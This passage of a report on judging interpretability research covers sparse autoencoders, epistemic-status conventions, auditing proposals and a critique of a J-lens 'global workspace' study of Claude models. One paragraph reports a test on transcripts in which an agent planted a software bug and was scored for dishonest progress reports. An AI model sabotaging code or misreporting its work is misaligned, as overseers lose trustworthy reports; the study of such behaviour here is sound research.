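| 2022 | Sparse coding finds clearer units than neurons | Held in a small model, 2023, and a large one, 2024 | None needed | Merged items separate in larger dictionaries: found for some |
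| 2022 | Robust networks have less superposition | Mixed, 2025 | The effect depends on the task and the network's capacity | Simple tasks with spare capacity allow more features: needs an independent test |
| 2023 | Dictionaries approach one set of true features | Doubtful: items vary between training runs | Overlap between features prevents a unique answer | Reducing overlap makes features recoverable: early support in specially trained models |
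| 2023 | Dictionary items are good for monitoring concepts | Simple probes did as well or better, 2025 | Use SAEs to explore and probes to monitor | None specific enough to fail |
| Before 2024 | Every feature is one direction | Failed for days and months | Some features have several dimensions | Other concepts have curved representations: some found by 2026 |

On this record, the programme progressed clearly until about 2024. Researchers used the hypothesis to design a method that worked on a model far larger than the toy model and turned up things nobody had been looking for. Results since then have been mixed. Several revisions mainly lower the original ambitions, and the one about monitoring has produced nothing that could fail a test. Others led to new findings, so it would be wrong to call the programme degenerate.

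The hard core has gained the least support. After four years, there is still no accepted measurement that could show that a large language model has fewer features than dimensions. An assessor could reasonably call superposition proven in toy networks, plausible in language models and well worth pursuing. Lakatos also thought that supporters rarely abandon a programme until a better one exists, and parameter decomposition hasn't yet matched what SAEs did on a production model.

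### Is usefulness evidence of truth?

Usefulness can be evidence of truth, to the extent that the method would have been less useful if the framework were false. Suppose an assessor thinks it equally likely that an SAE's items are the units a model really uses and that they are only roughly aligned with something relevant. Steering with them works 90% of the time in the first case and 70% in the second. After one success, the probability of the first is

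0.90 × 0.50 / (0.90 × 0.50 + 0.70 × 0.50) ≈ 0.56.

The success barely matters because steering would probably have worked anyway. Partly random dictionaries edited facts as well as fully trained ones, which suggests that the two percentages may really be this close.

Success on one task may not even carry over to another. Joshi and colleagues mention a linear probe that was highly accurate, although steering along its direction did not reliably change behaviour. They compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. A proxy task that only tests predictions can't distinguish two accounts that differ about interventions. They see causal analysis as a complement to the pragmatic approach because it can help specify when success on a proxy should generalise.

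Poor performance on a practical task is also weak evidence that a framework is false. The SAEs did worse than a simple probe at detecting harmful intent, but this was not evidence against the linear representation hypothesis. A correct account of a network might be too complicated to be useful.

The base64 result is better evidence than most steering results because the feature's activity suggested a distinction the researchers hadn't thought of, and decoding the strings confirmed it without relying on the SAE. The assessor should log success on a proxy task as evidence for the method, and count it as evidence for the framework too only if rival frameworks would have led them to expect failure.

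## Stating confidence and reviewing unfinished work

By now an assessor might be nearly sure of one claim about the atlas, give another a 10% chance and have no opinion on a third. None of this helps someone who reads only the team's abstract. Authors need a way to state their uncertainty, and reviewers need a way to judge work that has no final result.

### Status lines and confidence tags

Posts on LessWrong, a forum where interpretability researchers often discuss their work, commonly open with a line headed "Epistemic status". The Effective Altruism Forum has the same custom. *Epistemic status*, an explainer published there in 2022, recommends that writers disclose their possible biases, their qualifications, how much effort they put in, who gave them feedback, and the main reasons they believe their conclusion. One of the real status lines it quotes gives a rough count of hours worked.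 The main reasons may be the most useful item to disclose, because a post can contain pages of data that played no part in convincing its author.

The essayist Gwern uses a stricter system, described in *About This Website*. One tag records how complete a page is, from loose notes to "finished". A second gives Gwern's confidence in one of eight terms, from "certain" through "likely", "possible" and "unlikely" to "impossible". A third ranks the importance of the topic. Because Gwern rates completeness and confidence separately, a finished essay can defend an improbable idea, which Gwern thinks may be worth examining if the potential benefit is large enough. Under the site's 2026 style guide, prose should be unhedged, and probabilities should be given in terms from the same list.

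One tag per essay is too coarse for a framework with several claims. Suppose the atlas team gives its three main claims credences of 97%, 60% and 10%. The chance that all three are true can't exceed 10%, so an honest tag for the whole paper would be something like "highly unlikely", even though its best-supported claim is almost certainly right. Gwern also uses the same tag for how well supported an essay is and how likely its ideas are to be right, which can differ because a careful study can support a false conclusion.

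### Reasoning transparency

Muehlhauser wrote *Reasoning Transparency* (2017) for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker, to help readers answer the question "How should I update my view in response to this?" He makes three main recommendations:

- open with a summary that links to the relevant sections;
- indicate which considerations matter most to the conclusions;
- say how confident you are in each major claim and what kind of support you have for it.

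The kinds of support Muehlhauser has in mind include a careful reading of studies one is qualified to judge, a quick skim of studies one isn't, expert opinion, a simple argument or a vague impression. Authors can't examine everything, but they can quickly say which of these they are relying on. In a report on insomnia, he wrote "Supposedly (I haven't checked)" before a claim about a device for measuring sleep. He also recommends describing the research process, including its shortcuts. One of his examples is a review that took less than an hour and considered only systematic reviews from a single source.

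He would state important claims more precisely than minor ones. "Seems likely" is enough for a side remark, but a central claim may deserve a probability. In the insomnia report, he described a list of about 70 systematic reviews as "fairly complete" and added in a footnote that he was 70% confident he had missed fewer than five reviews of a specified kind, a claim that someone could check.

A probability alone doesn't show how easily new evidence would change it. A researcher might give a claim 50% because four careful replications split evenly, or because nobody has tested it and 50% seemed a neutral guess. One new experiment should change the untested estimate much more. Muehlhauser quotes a forecast that addresses this by giving a chance of "at least 10% with moderate robustness, and at least 1% with high robustness".

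He thinks most analysts shouldn't be as thorough as his extreme example, a charity review with 125 endnotes. His secondary recommendations, such as giving page numbers and sharing data and code, are familiar from scientific practice, but statements of confidence are much rarer in scientific papers.

### A vague status line, rewritten

The atlas team might begin its post like this:

> Epistemic status: exploratory, but we're fairly confident. Feedback welcome!

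Readers can't tell what the team is confident about, or why. A better version would be:

> Epistemic status: We have spent three months on one model, using prompts like "The capital of France is". We are 97% confident that the activation at the last word encodes the country, because a probe can identify the country on new prompts. We have tried few other wordings, and we would change our minds if the probe's accuracy fell to chance on those. We are 60% confident that the part we patch encodes the country and not the answer. Patching changed the answer in 93 of 100 prompts, but we may have just copied the answer itself, such as "Rome". If a patch from a prompt about Japan's currency made the model answer "yen" when asked for France's capital, our confidence would fall below 10%. We give a 10% chance that one store serves both capitals and currencies. This is a guess, because we haven't tested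 it, and separate mechanisms would explain our results equally well. If disabling the components for capitals also ruined the model's answers about currencies but spared arithmetic, we would raise our estimate to about 70%. If its answers about currencies survived, we would lower it to below 1%.

The last two figures repeat the earlier calculation with Bayes' theorem, but start from 10% instead of 20%. A positive result gives

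0.10 × 0.95 / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 0.68.

As before, doubts about whether the team disabled the right components would pull both figures back towards 10%.

The new version is much longer, but a reader can now dispute one number without rejecting the paper. Readers can also check the numbers over time. If about six in ten of a team's 60% claims turn out right, its future 60% claims deserve some trust. Gwern has considered adding long-term predictions to essays for a similar reason, to get feedback on the ideas from later events.

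### Do the labels inform or excuse?

*Epistemic statuses are lazy, and that is a good thing* argues that mainstream publishing expects writers to stand behind a piece completely, so an attack on the piece becomes an attack on the writer. A status line makes it easier to share partial knowledge and to admit a mistake later. It can also make a piece easier to write. Raemon (2018), in *[Feature Idea] Epistemic Status*, mentioned a LessWrong writer whose post sounded much more confident than she was, because she found it harder to think while trying to sound modest.

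Raemon's post proposed adding a field to LessWrong with a few fixed options, such as "Exploratory", "My Best Guess" and "Authoritative", along with optional free text. The commenter quanticle supported fixed options because writers had come to use the free-form lines for wit and signalling, and said they now ignored most of them. According to quanticle, a blogger called muflax began with simple belief tags, Gwern turned them into a scale, and Scott Alexander made them free-form. Another commenter complained that fixed options lose nuance. Quanticle replied that this is a disadvantage for writers but makes it easier for readers to compare posts. A third commenter thought that writers should just explain their confidence in the text.

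This report has little evidence about how readers treat stated uncertainty. *Epistemic status* warns that readers often accept a post's conclusions despite a disclaimer at the top, especially when the author has some standing, and that adding the disclaimer may make writers wrongly think they have done enough. It recommends repeating serious doubts in the body. This is an experienced user's observation, and quanticle is only one reader, so neither shows how common the problem is.

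Still, an assessor can catch the worst misuse by reading the abstract without the status line. If the abstract includes the claim that "language models use an internal atlas" but the team gives the shared store a 10% probability in the status line, the abstract contradicts the team's own estimate. The team should rewrite it, because many people will read only the abstract.

### What a venue can accept

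The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* mainly asks reviewers whether the evidence supports the claims and whether some of its readers would be interested in the findings. A paper can meet both criteria without giving a final answer or presenting a method that beats its rivals. For example, the journal published the survey of open problems by Sharkey and colleagues, which is largely about what the field can't yet do.

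Under these criteria, the atlas team could publish its probe and its patching result and present the shared store as a hypothesis. If a reviewer objects that the evidence doesn't support "language models use an internal atlas", the team can either run more experiments or claim less, which takes an afternoon. The requirement that results be interesting is also easy to meet, since a clear failure of the currency experiment would interest anyone planning to look for a shared store.

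Position papers, by contrast, argue for a view, usually about what researchers should do, and should address serious opposing views. ICML and NeurIPS, two of the largest machine-learning conferences, introduced tracks for them in 2024 and 2025 respectively. Reviewers can recommend a well-argued paper without agreeing with it. The atlas team could use a position paper to argue that researchers should test for shared stores before building separate tools for each kind of fact. That argument could be good even if the store turned out not to exist. But acceptance would not add to the evidence for the store, so citing the paper as evidence that models have atlases would be a misuse of it.

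### Reviewing that continues after publication

Journals and conferences usually review a paper once, but much of what people learn about it comes later. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) opens with two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about how a network performs the same task. A third paper later found that both were partly right, but that their results were not directly comparable because of how the researchers had run their experiments.

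People who read only a paper can also miss later checks posted in comment threads. In one LessWrong comment, a researcher reported using a stricter method to retest the well-known GPT-2 small circuit for sentences like "Mary gave a book to John". The circuit recovered only a fraction of the original effect, and the researcher was unsure how to interpret the numbers.

Lan and colleagues propose supplementing peer review with a platform for continuous review, where researchers would post replications, negative results, small extensions and criticisms, and revise them at any time. Public profiles would give reviewers some credit for this work. Good advice that recurs could become guidelines, which users would debate on dedicated pages.

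The proposal includes a claim-dependency graph. A user enters a claim and links it to whatever it depends on, which can be another claim, an assumption or a single plot. Each of these can have its own links, so readers can trace a claim back through its sources. Users can mark links as weak or strong and make their own versions of a graph when they disagree. When somebody refutes a claim, the system lowers the scores of the claims that depend on it and alerts people who follow those claims.

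For the atlas, the argument for the shared store depends on the claim that the patched part carries the country. That claim depends on the patching experiment and on the assumption that the experiment didn't just copy the answer. If the Japan test returns "yen", the graph shows that the argument has lost one of its supports.

A graph could also show when agreement isn't independent. In an example from *Epistemic status*, B believes something because A does, and C believes it because A and B both do. A and B then notice that C agrees and become more confident. All three opinions rest on A's original reason, which a graph would put at the bottom of every chain.

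Automatic scores deserve more suspicion. If a claim needs three assumptions with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the chance that all three hold is about 0.50, but only if they are independent. If all three rest on the same 100 prompts, they may well all be right or all be wrong. Lan and colleagues treat such scores as suggestions for people to check, and admit that no graph can include everything a claim depends on.

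### An invented audit

To show what an audit would involve, Lan and colleagues made up a study of a model that reads short patient descriptions and flags possible heart attacks. Its researchers used activation patching, and concluded that certain components do the reasoning behind the "urgent" label. The auditors take nine steps:

1. Define the behaviour precisely. The model should answer "urgent" to symptoms such as chest pressure with pain spreading to the arm.
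2. Fix the model version, code, random seeds, hardware and test set.
3. Read a sample of the prompts, including the altered ones in which the researchers replaced key symptoms.
4. Check that the altered prompts are still fluent and that the model gives the correct label less often.
5. Retrace the search from whole layers down to single heads and words.
6. Record the results for normal, altered and patched runs.
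7. Repeat the main results on a small scale with new seeds and held-out prompts.
8. Examine the measure of success.
9. Decide what the study supports and what the researchers must redo.

The study passes the first seven steps but fails the eighth because it measured only the probability of "urgent". The auditors instead use the logit difference, which is the logit for "urgent" minus the logit for "non urgent". Logits are the scores a model converts into probabilities. By this measure, several of the supposedly important components have no effect or a negative one.

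A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the model gives "urgent" and "non urgent" a logit of 2 each, and some irrelevant third word a logit of 3. The probability of "urgent" is

e² / (e² + e² + e³) ≈ 0.21.

If a patch lowers only the third word's logit, from 3 to 0, that probability rises to about 0.47. The patch looks very effective, but the difference between the logits for "urgent" and "non urgent" hasn't changed.

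Lan and colleagues describe a fictional audit in which the auditors conclude that the study's central claim doesn't hold and that hospitals can't rely on it yet. The second conclusion follows, but the first is a little too strong. A bad measure leaves the claim unsupported but doesn't prove it false, and some of the components might survive the better measure. Because the audit is fictional, it also can't show how often real auditors would find such a mistake.

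### Objections to auditing

Lan and colleagues answer five objections. The first is that practical success is enough, so there is no need to audit the explanation if steering works. They reply that someone still has to define "works" and check that the tests resemble real use.

Two more objections are that standards would restrict researchers and that good ones are hard to write. Lan and colleagues answer that guidelines should be minimal, that the community should remove arbitrary ones, and that a study that can't meet a guideline should be marked as more uncertain instead of failing. These intentions are sensible, but a community might not keep to them, since checklists tend to grow.

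Another objection is that it is too early for standards. They reply that they want to start with drafts and open discussion, and that a larger, more varied field would be harder to organise. The last objection is that methods change too fast. They expect general approaches such as patching and steering to last, much as good programming habits outlast particular tools. This seems right for their broader advice, such as comparing results with a random network, but less certain for rules about a particular kind of dictionary.

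The practical difficulty is getting people to take part. The platform had no users when the paper was written, and checking other people's work currently earns little prestige. The researchers hope to test the idea through surveys and workshops.

### Five dimensions of evaluation

Barez and colleagues consider this proposal largely conceptual, a frank judgment given that three people worked on both papers. They want concrete measurements as well, and propose five dimensions:

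| Dimension | Question | One possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the method's importance scores match what happens when researchers intervene? | Correlation between scores and measured effects |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the identified components explain? | Share of prompts on which changing them has a meaningful effect |
| Stability | Do the findings survive new seeds, settings and wordings? | Agreement between repeated runs |
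| Causal validity | Are the components necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour? | Performance lost without them, and kept with them alone |
| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people? | Gain in people's accuracy when they predict the model's behaviour |

Researchers would first define the model, layers and behaviour, and choose baselines such as random directions or single neurons. They would then apply the method with several seeds and settings, and measure and report all five dimensions, along with the failures. Few methods will do well on all five. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explains 60% to 80% of the variation in a behaviour.

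Some of the measures need careful interpretation. Specificity, for instance, is the size of an intervention's effect on the target behaviour divided by the sum of its effects on the target and a set of control behaviours. An intervention that affects every behaviour equally scores 0.5 with one control behaviour and 0.1 with nine, so the score means little unless the researchers also list the controls.

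The measure for paraphrases is more straightforward. If s is the effect of an intervention on each rewording of a prompt, its consistency is

1 − variance of s / average of s².

Suppose patching the country has an effect of 0.8 on three wordings and none on a fourth. The average of s² is 0.48 and the variance is 0.12, so consistency is 0.75. The atlas team should also report the fourth wording, since it may show where the mechanism stops working.

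Barez and colleagues acknowledge that other measures might suit some cases better, that thresholds are partly arbitrary, and that full evaluations are expensive, particularly those with human participants. Another gap is that none of the five dimensions directly tests whether a different explanation would score just as well. A false explanation could also help people predict a model's ordinary behaviour, as long as it gives the right answers on ordinary prompts.

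### A one-page review form

The form below has a line for rivals for this reason. Authors can fill in one copy for each major claim and submit it with the paper. The example is the claim with the least support, the shared store:

| Line | How to answer without a solution | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | State it without the suggestive name, and name the model and prompts | One set of activations serves questions about capitals and currencies in this model |
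| Type | Choose one: definition, existence, method, cause, generality, analogy or usefulness | Existence |
| Evidence | Give the strongest result, or write "none" | None that separates this from the rival; patching worked only for capitals |
| Control | Name the comparison in which the effect should be absent, even if nobody has run it | Arithmetic should survive when we disable the store; not yet run |
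| Rival | Describe the best explanation that the results don't exclude | Two separate mechanisms both read the word "France" |
| Possible refutation | Describe a result that would count against the claim, and the checks needed to trust it | Disabling the components ruins capitals but spares currencies |
| Credence | Give a number or range, and say what it rests on | 10%, a guess that one good experiment could change |
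| Next test | Name the cheapest experiment that could separate the claim from its rival, and its cost | Disable the components and ask about currencies; two weeks |

None of these lines requires the claim to be true. A team with no evidence can still describe a rival claim, and one that can't run the next test can say what access or instrument it lacks. If nobody can think of what would refute the claim, the authors should say so and call it a definition, a metaphor or a question. An author who can't honestly choose a number can write "no estimate" and explain why.

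Reviewers should write down their own credence and best rival explanation before reading the authors' answers, to avoid anchoring on the authors' numbers. Large disagreements then show which claims to examine. If a reviewer gives the shared store 40% and the team gives it 10%, the reviewer may know of related evidence, or may have mistaken the patching result for a test of the store. Outside commentators can use the same lines, and so can the authors a year later.

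An empty evidence line is acceptable if the paper presents the claim as a hypothesis. If the abstract presents the same claim as a finding, reviewers have reason to send the paper back.

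## A full assessment: the claim that language models have a global workspace

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic argue that language models keep a small set of internal representations that they can report and reason with, alongside a much larger amount of automatic processing. The paper takes its central concept from a theory of human consciousness, so an assessor has to find out how much of that theory its dozens of experiments support.

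### Global workspace theory

The theory goes back to Bernard Baars, who in 1988 described the brain as a collection of specialised processors that work in parallel and mostly independently. One recognises faces, for example, while another controls posture. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that all the processors can read. Supporters of the theory call this sharing "broadcast". We can then talk about the information, reason with it or use it for a new task. The workspace holds very little at once, so pieces of information compete to enter it.

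Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux turned this into a theory about neurons, in which entry to the workspace is all or nothing. A barely visible picture may cause activity in specialised circuits that soon fades. If the activity crosses a threshold, it suddenly spreads through much of the brain about a quarter of a second later and sustains itself, which they call ignition. Dehaene and Naccache summarise the theory in one of three commentaries that Anthropic invited and published as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026).

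"Conscious" here means available for reasoning, speech and action. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether models feel anything.

### The J-lens, term by term

The team began by looking for information that a model could put into words. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers "8", and "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. If the model works out the animal first, some activation in the middle layers should represent a spider. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later.

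Suppose someone slightly changes the activation h at layer ℓ and position t. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final activations at that position and at later ones. For very small changes the effect is proportional to the change, and a matrix called the Jacobian records it. Gurnee and colleagues average this matrix:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t.

E is the average over starting positions t, affected positions t′ and 1,000 prompts that resemble pretraining text. If a change along some direction raises the score for "spider" by 3 in one prompt and lowers it by 3 in another, the effects average to zero and the lens does not register that direction. If the change instead raises the score by 1 in nearly every prompt, the lens registers it. The averaging is meant to separate a general disposition to say a word from an effect that occurs in only one context.

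To read an activation, the researchers compute

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h)).

From right to left, J_ℓ h estimates what the activation contributes to the final layer, norm applies the model's usual rescaling, W_U is the model's own matrix for turning a final activation into a score for every token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a list of tokens ranked by probability.

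An older tool, the logit lens, leaves out J_ℓ and so treats every layer as if it used the same coordinates. Suppose the final layer uses the first of two numbers for "spider" and the second for "ant", while a middle layer reverses them. The middle activation (0, 3) then represents a spider, but the logit lens decodes it as "ant". J_ℓ would swap the numbers, giving (3, 0), so the J-lens would correctly output "spider".

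### The J-space

Each token has a direction in each layer, its J-lens vector, which is one row of the matrix W_U J_ℓ. There are more tokens than dimensions, so combinations of these vectors may be able to produce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of points formed by adding positive amounts of at most k J-lens vectors. They usually set k to 25 or less, a choice they call "somewhat arbitrary". The J-space part of an activation is the nearest point in the J-space, and the remainder lies outside the J-space.

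Every language model, even one with random weights, has a J-space by this definition. The hypothesis is that the contents of the J-space do what a workspace does.

### What the paper claims

Gurnee and colleagues claim five functional properties:

- Report: the model can name the contents when asked.
- Directed modulation: instructions can bring a concept into the J-space.
- Internal reasoning: unspoken intermediate steps pass through it.
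- Flexible generalisation: many different operations can use the same content.
- Selectivity: routine processing does not depend on it.

They also claim that the J-space acts as a workspace only in a middle band of layers, that it holds little at a time, and that the model's weights amplify and copy its contents more than other information.

The researchers do not claim that models reproduce the whole architecture described by global workspace theory. Transformers have no obviously separate input processors, and within a single pass, later layers do not feed back into earlier ones. The researchers are also unsure whether anything in the model corresponds to ignition, and they think the J-lens captures the underlying workspace only approximately.

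The title refers to "Language Models", but the main experiments use only models from Anthropic's Claude family, and most of the results come from Sonnet 4.5. The work is exploratory under the default rule. The team searched for reportable representations and then found, "rather surprisingly", that these had the other properties too.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind wrote another of the invited commentaries. Nanda divides the paper into four claims:

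- Scientific: during a single pass, models store some intermediate results in a "cognitive space".
- Methodological: the logit lens and the J-lens both find this space, and the J-lens does it better.
- Pragmatic: the J-lens is useful in practice, for example in alignment audits, which look for signs that a model has harmful goals.
- Philosophical: the space is analogous to a global workspace.

He accepts the first two, is partly persuaded of the third and declines to judge the fourth.

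### Swapping an unspoken step

The best evidence for the scientific claim comes from swaps. The researchers measure how much of an activation lies along the J-lens vectors for "spider" and "ant", exchange the two amounts, and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. After this swap, the model outputs 6 as the number of legs on the animal that spins webs.

Gurnee and colleagues tried this on 50 prompts that each required one unspoken step, using a randomly chosen replacement of the same kind. The answer changed to match the replacement in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

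These trials don't show that the J-space is special, because other directions for "spider" might work just as well. The team therefore built a second set of directions without the J-lens, by averaging activations over prompts that imply the same concept and subtracting the average for all concepts. They split each of these directions into a part inside the J-space, typically with 10% to 15% of the variance, and a part outside it. They then repeated the swap on 90 prompts:

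| What they swapped | Share of answers that changed to match |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 60% |
| The part of the other direction inside the J-space | 61% |
| The part outside | 28% |
| The part outside, with the concept's J-space contents held at their original values | 6% |

The 28% looks like a problem for the claim, since the part outside the J-space shouldn't matter much. The last row suggests that later layers use this part to write the concept back into the J-space, because most of the effect disappeared when the researchers prevented that.

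Two other examples are harder to explain as simple recall. Sonnet 4.5 completed a couplet with "the coming fight". When the researchers swapped the planned rhyme "fight" for "light", the model wrote "morning light", so the swap also changed the word before the rhyme. When Opus 4.5 computed (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the lens in successively later layers.

The evidence for flexible use is more mixed. The team swapped "France" for "China" in prompts about capitals, languages and continents, and made similar swaps with months, animals and number words. The correct new answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials (40%), and in 101 (53%) when the team doubled the strength of the swap. Countries worked best and number words worked poorly. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that number words may have done poorly because the model computes with small numbers outside the J-space, or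 because the vectors for number tokens don't match how the model represents numbers. The first explanation would limit the claim, while the second would point to a flaw in the method. Nobody has yet distinguished between them, so these trials should still count as failures.

### Routine tasks and flexible ones

To test selectivity, the researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages that never named the language they were written in, and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model processed the question. Asked which language the passage was in, the model now answered French. Asked for a famous author in that language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it still detected a French sentence inserted into the text. The pattern held across eight passages.

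Line lengths gave a similar result. A model that continues a text with fixed line widths has to track the number of characters. Swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't move the line breaks, but it did change the model's answers to questions about the count. When asked for the length, the model answered 65 instead of 46, and when asked for the first letter of the number, it answered "S" instead of "F".

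A broader test removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position across a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. Performance on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a given text barely fell, even with the widest band. Accuracy on multi-step recall fell to near zero. Performance on translation, summarising and writing sonnets dropped well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it had to answer at once.

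These results fit the theory, but almost any kind of damage might affect difficult tasks first, and writing a sonnet is harder than classifying a review as positive. A control with random directions makes this explanation less likely. A different intervention that ruins the routine tasks and spares the reasoning would be more convincing evidence against it.

The definition of "routine" could also make selectivity untestable. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that independence from the J-space could serve as an operational definition of automaticity. With that definition, no experiment could show that an automatic task needs the J-space, so selectivity would be true by definition. To keep the claim testable, researchers would have to sort the tasks into routine and flexible before removing anything.

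### How much fits, and in which layers

The J-space part never explains more than 10% of the variance in the model's activations beyond what random directions would explain. Its measured capacity depends on the counting method. About 25 J-lens vectors are active at once, if one stops counting when another vector would improve the approximation no more than a random direction. When the model read lists of unrelated words, about six of the words it had read appeared somewhere in the middle layers at any moment, and only one or two in any single layer. When all the words were animals, nearly the whole list of 80 appeared after the model had read the first few, including animals it hadn't reached yet. The vectors seem to have represented the category, so the number of active words is a poor measure of how many ideas are present.

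To find the layers that act as a workspace, the researchers compared the J-lens vectors of different layers. For each layer, they calculated how similar every token's vector is to every other token's, then used centered kernel alignment (CKA) to check whether two layers had the same pattern of similarities. In Sonnet 4.5, the layers fall into three blocks, which the researchers call sensory (roughly the first third), workspace (a long middle block) and motor (a short final block). Other statistics change at about the same places. The researchers put the workspace between 38% and 92% of the way through the model.

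This is the least secure of the structural findings. Gurnee and colleagues note that the transitions are more gradual in some models, and that sampling only some of the layers makes them look sharper than they are. They also admit that they chose where the workspace ends in a "somewhat post-hoc" way, and that they have no principled definition separating workspace representations from motor ones. Where the workspace starts is also uncertain, since the early layers may hold nothing the model could put into words, or the averaged Jacobian may fail to read them because they are so far from the output.

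### The replication on Qwen

Nanda and two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, received a draft before publication and tried to reproduce the results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from another company. They computed the J-lens from 25 prompts instead of 1,000. This difference should matter little, since the original team found 10 prompts were almost enough.

| Experiment | Result on Qwen |
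|---|---|
| Naming an item after a swap | Weak but positive effect |
| Holding a concept in mind while writing something else | Moderate success |
| Blocks of similar layers | Present but less clean, with four or five bands |
| Prompts in several languages | Reproduced, for both reading and swapping |
| Typos | Reproduced |
| Word association | Low scores, which Nanda attributes to a test that allowed only one right answer |
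| Multi-step recall | Swapping the intermediate step had a weak effect; swapping the answer worked better throughout |
| Rhyming poetry | Failed |
| Arithmetic | Failed |

The result for multi-step recall matters because it supports a rival explanation that Nanda describes. Consider "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". A model might get from champagne to France and from France to Paris. But it might also detect a general Frenchness in the word "champagne" and, separately, a request for a capital. If the model represents Paris as roughly

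Paris = Frenchness + capital,

it can simply add the two, without ever identifying the country. Since France would be Frenchness plus "country", swapping France for China would also replace the Frenchness, and the model would say "Beijing". The swap would succeed even though there was no intermediate step.

The two explanations predict different timing. If the model identifies France first, swapping France (the intermediate step) should take effect in earlier layers than swapping Paris (the answer). If it only adds two ingredients, both swaps should work equally well in the same layers. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate step took effect a median of about 17% earlier, which is evidence against the second explanation. In Qwen, swapping the answer worked at least as well as swapping the intermediate step at every point. Nanda thinks his questions were too easy, with too many pairs like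 France and Paris.

He also suspects that experimenter error or Qwen's weaker abilities caused the failures in poetry and arithmetic. He may be right, but these three experiments test the use of unspoken steps most directly, and he had found the poetry and arithmetic results in Claude particularly convincing. He is therefore being generous when he says he replicated the core claims. The multilingual result does show that the J-lens can find and change unspoken content in a second family of models. It is still unclear whether Qwen's reasoning passes through that content in several steps.

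His team also made a new finding in Qwen, where Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean" appeared in the lens when the model processed puns, crossword clues and lines of poetry. Steering against them made the model miss puns more often. Nanda calls this preliminary, and the team picked the prompts because the tokens were strongly present in them.

### Hoel's charge

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel made the most fundamental objection in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*, published in his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective. He argues that testing a theory of consciousness requires comparing its prediction of what someone is conscious of with independent evidence that could contradict it, usually the person's own report. If the theory equates being conscious of something with being able to report it, the report can never contradict the prediction,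 so it can't test the theory.

The J-lens measures how strongly an activation disposes a model towards output. Hoel argues that the workspace therefore consists of reportable content by construction, so finding that it is reportable proves nothing. He points out that the logit lens, an even more direct measure of output, captures much of the same structure. The last layers predict the output best, and they fall outside the workspace only because of a boundary the researchers drew afterwards.

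To see how far this goes, one can ask of each finding whether it could have come out otherwise, given how the researchers chose the J-lens vectors:

| Finding | Did the choice of vectors guarantee it? |
|---|---|
| Swapping "Soccer" for "Rugby" changes the sport the model says it thought of | Largely, because the lens picks directions that make a word more likely |
| Swapping only the part of a concept inside the J-space puts the new word among the model's five likeliest answers in 59% of trials; swapping the part outside does so in 5% | Partly, because removing the J-space part removes most of the average push towards saying the word |
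| Later layers amplify J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions | Partly, because directions that strongly affect the output probably have strong effects on the way there |
| Swapping "spider" for "ant" changes 8 legs to 6 | No, because the lens chose the vector for its effect on the word "ant", and something else in the model has to turn ants into 6 |
| Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changes the author the model names | No, for the same reason |
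| The workspace ends before the last layers | The researchers set this boundary after seeing the data |

Hoel is right about the first row, and Gurnee and colleagues say they expected that result by construction. He goes too far when he asks how reportability could fail to involve internal reasoning. A model could use one representation of a spider to count legs and a separate one to say "spider". Something like this happens with line lengths, where the model wraps its lines using a count that swaps in the J-space don't affect. Dehaene and Naccache mention earlier work in which a model's account of how it added two numbers had little to do with how it got the result. It was therefore an open question whether the directions for saying a word would also be used in reasoning, and in Claude they often are.

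One experiment tested a prediction of the researchers' own account. If models reason with representations of things they could say, then teaching a model what to say when asked to reflect should change its behaviour even when nobody asks. The researchers trained Haiku 4.5 to reflect honestly when interrupted during its work. They then tested it, without interruptions, on transcripts in which an agent had planted a software bug and had to report on its progress. Training lowered the model's average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing 176 J-lens vectors for words related to ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the untrained model's at 0.25. On a second benchmark, training lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.05, and removing the vectors reversed only part of the drop.

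This prediction could easily have failed, but Nanda considers it weak support for the workspace account because other theories could have led to the same training. For instance, one might expect a model to behave more honestly after training on thousands of honest reflections, whatever its internal organisation.

Hoel's second argument is about whether the three blocks appear in language models generally. Someone else ran Anthropic's released code on a range of open models and found no sharp division into three blocks. Hoel calls these results early and doesn't rely on them, and they weren't an exact replication. Together with the four or five bands in Qwen, they are a reason to doubt that the three blocks are a general feature of language models. They have much less bearing on the swaps, which could work in a model with any number of blocks.

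An AI researcher who commented on Hoel's post proposed the best rival to the philosophical claim. On this view, a transformer keeps some readable directions for intermediate results and many later components reuse them, as one would expect of any network that has to chain steps efficiently. Calling this a global workspace adds no predictions. The swap results can't be used to choose between the two descriptions because both predict them. Evidence for a workspace has to come from features that efficient reuse doesn't require, such as ignition and competition for entry.

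### All-or-none entry

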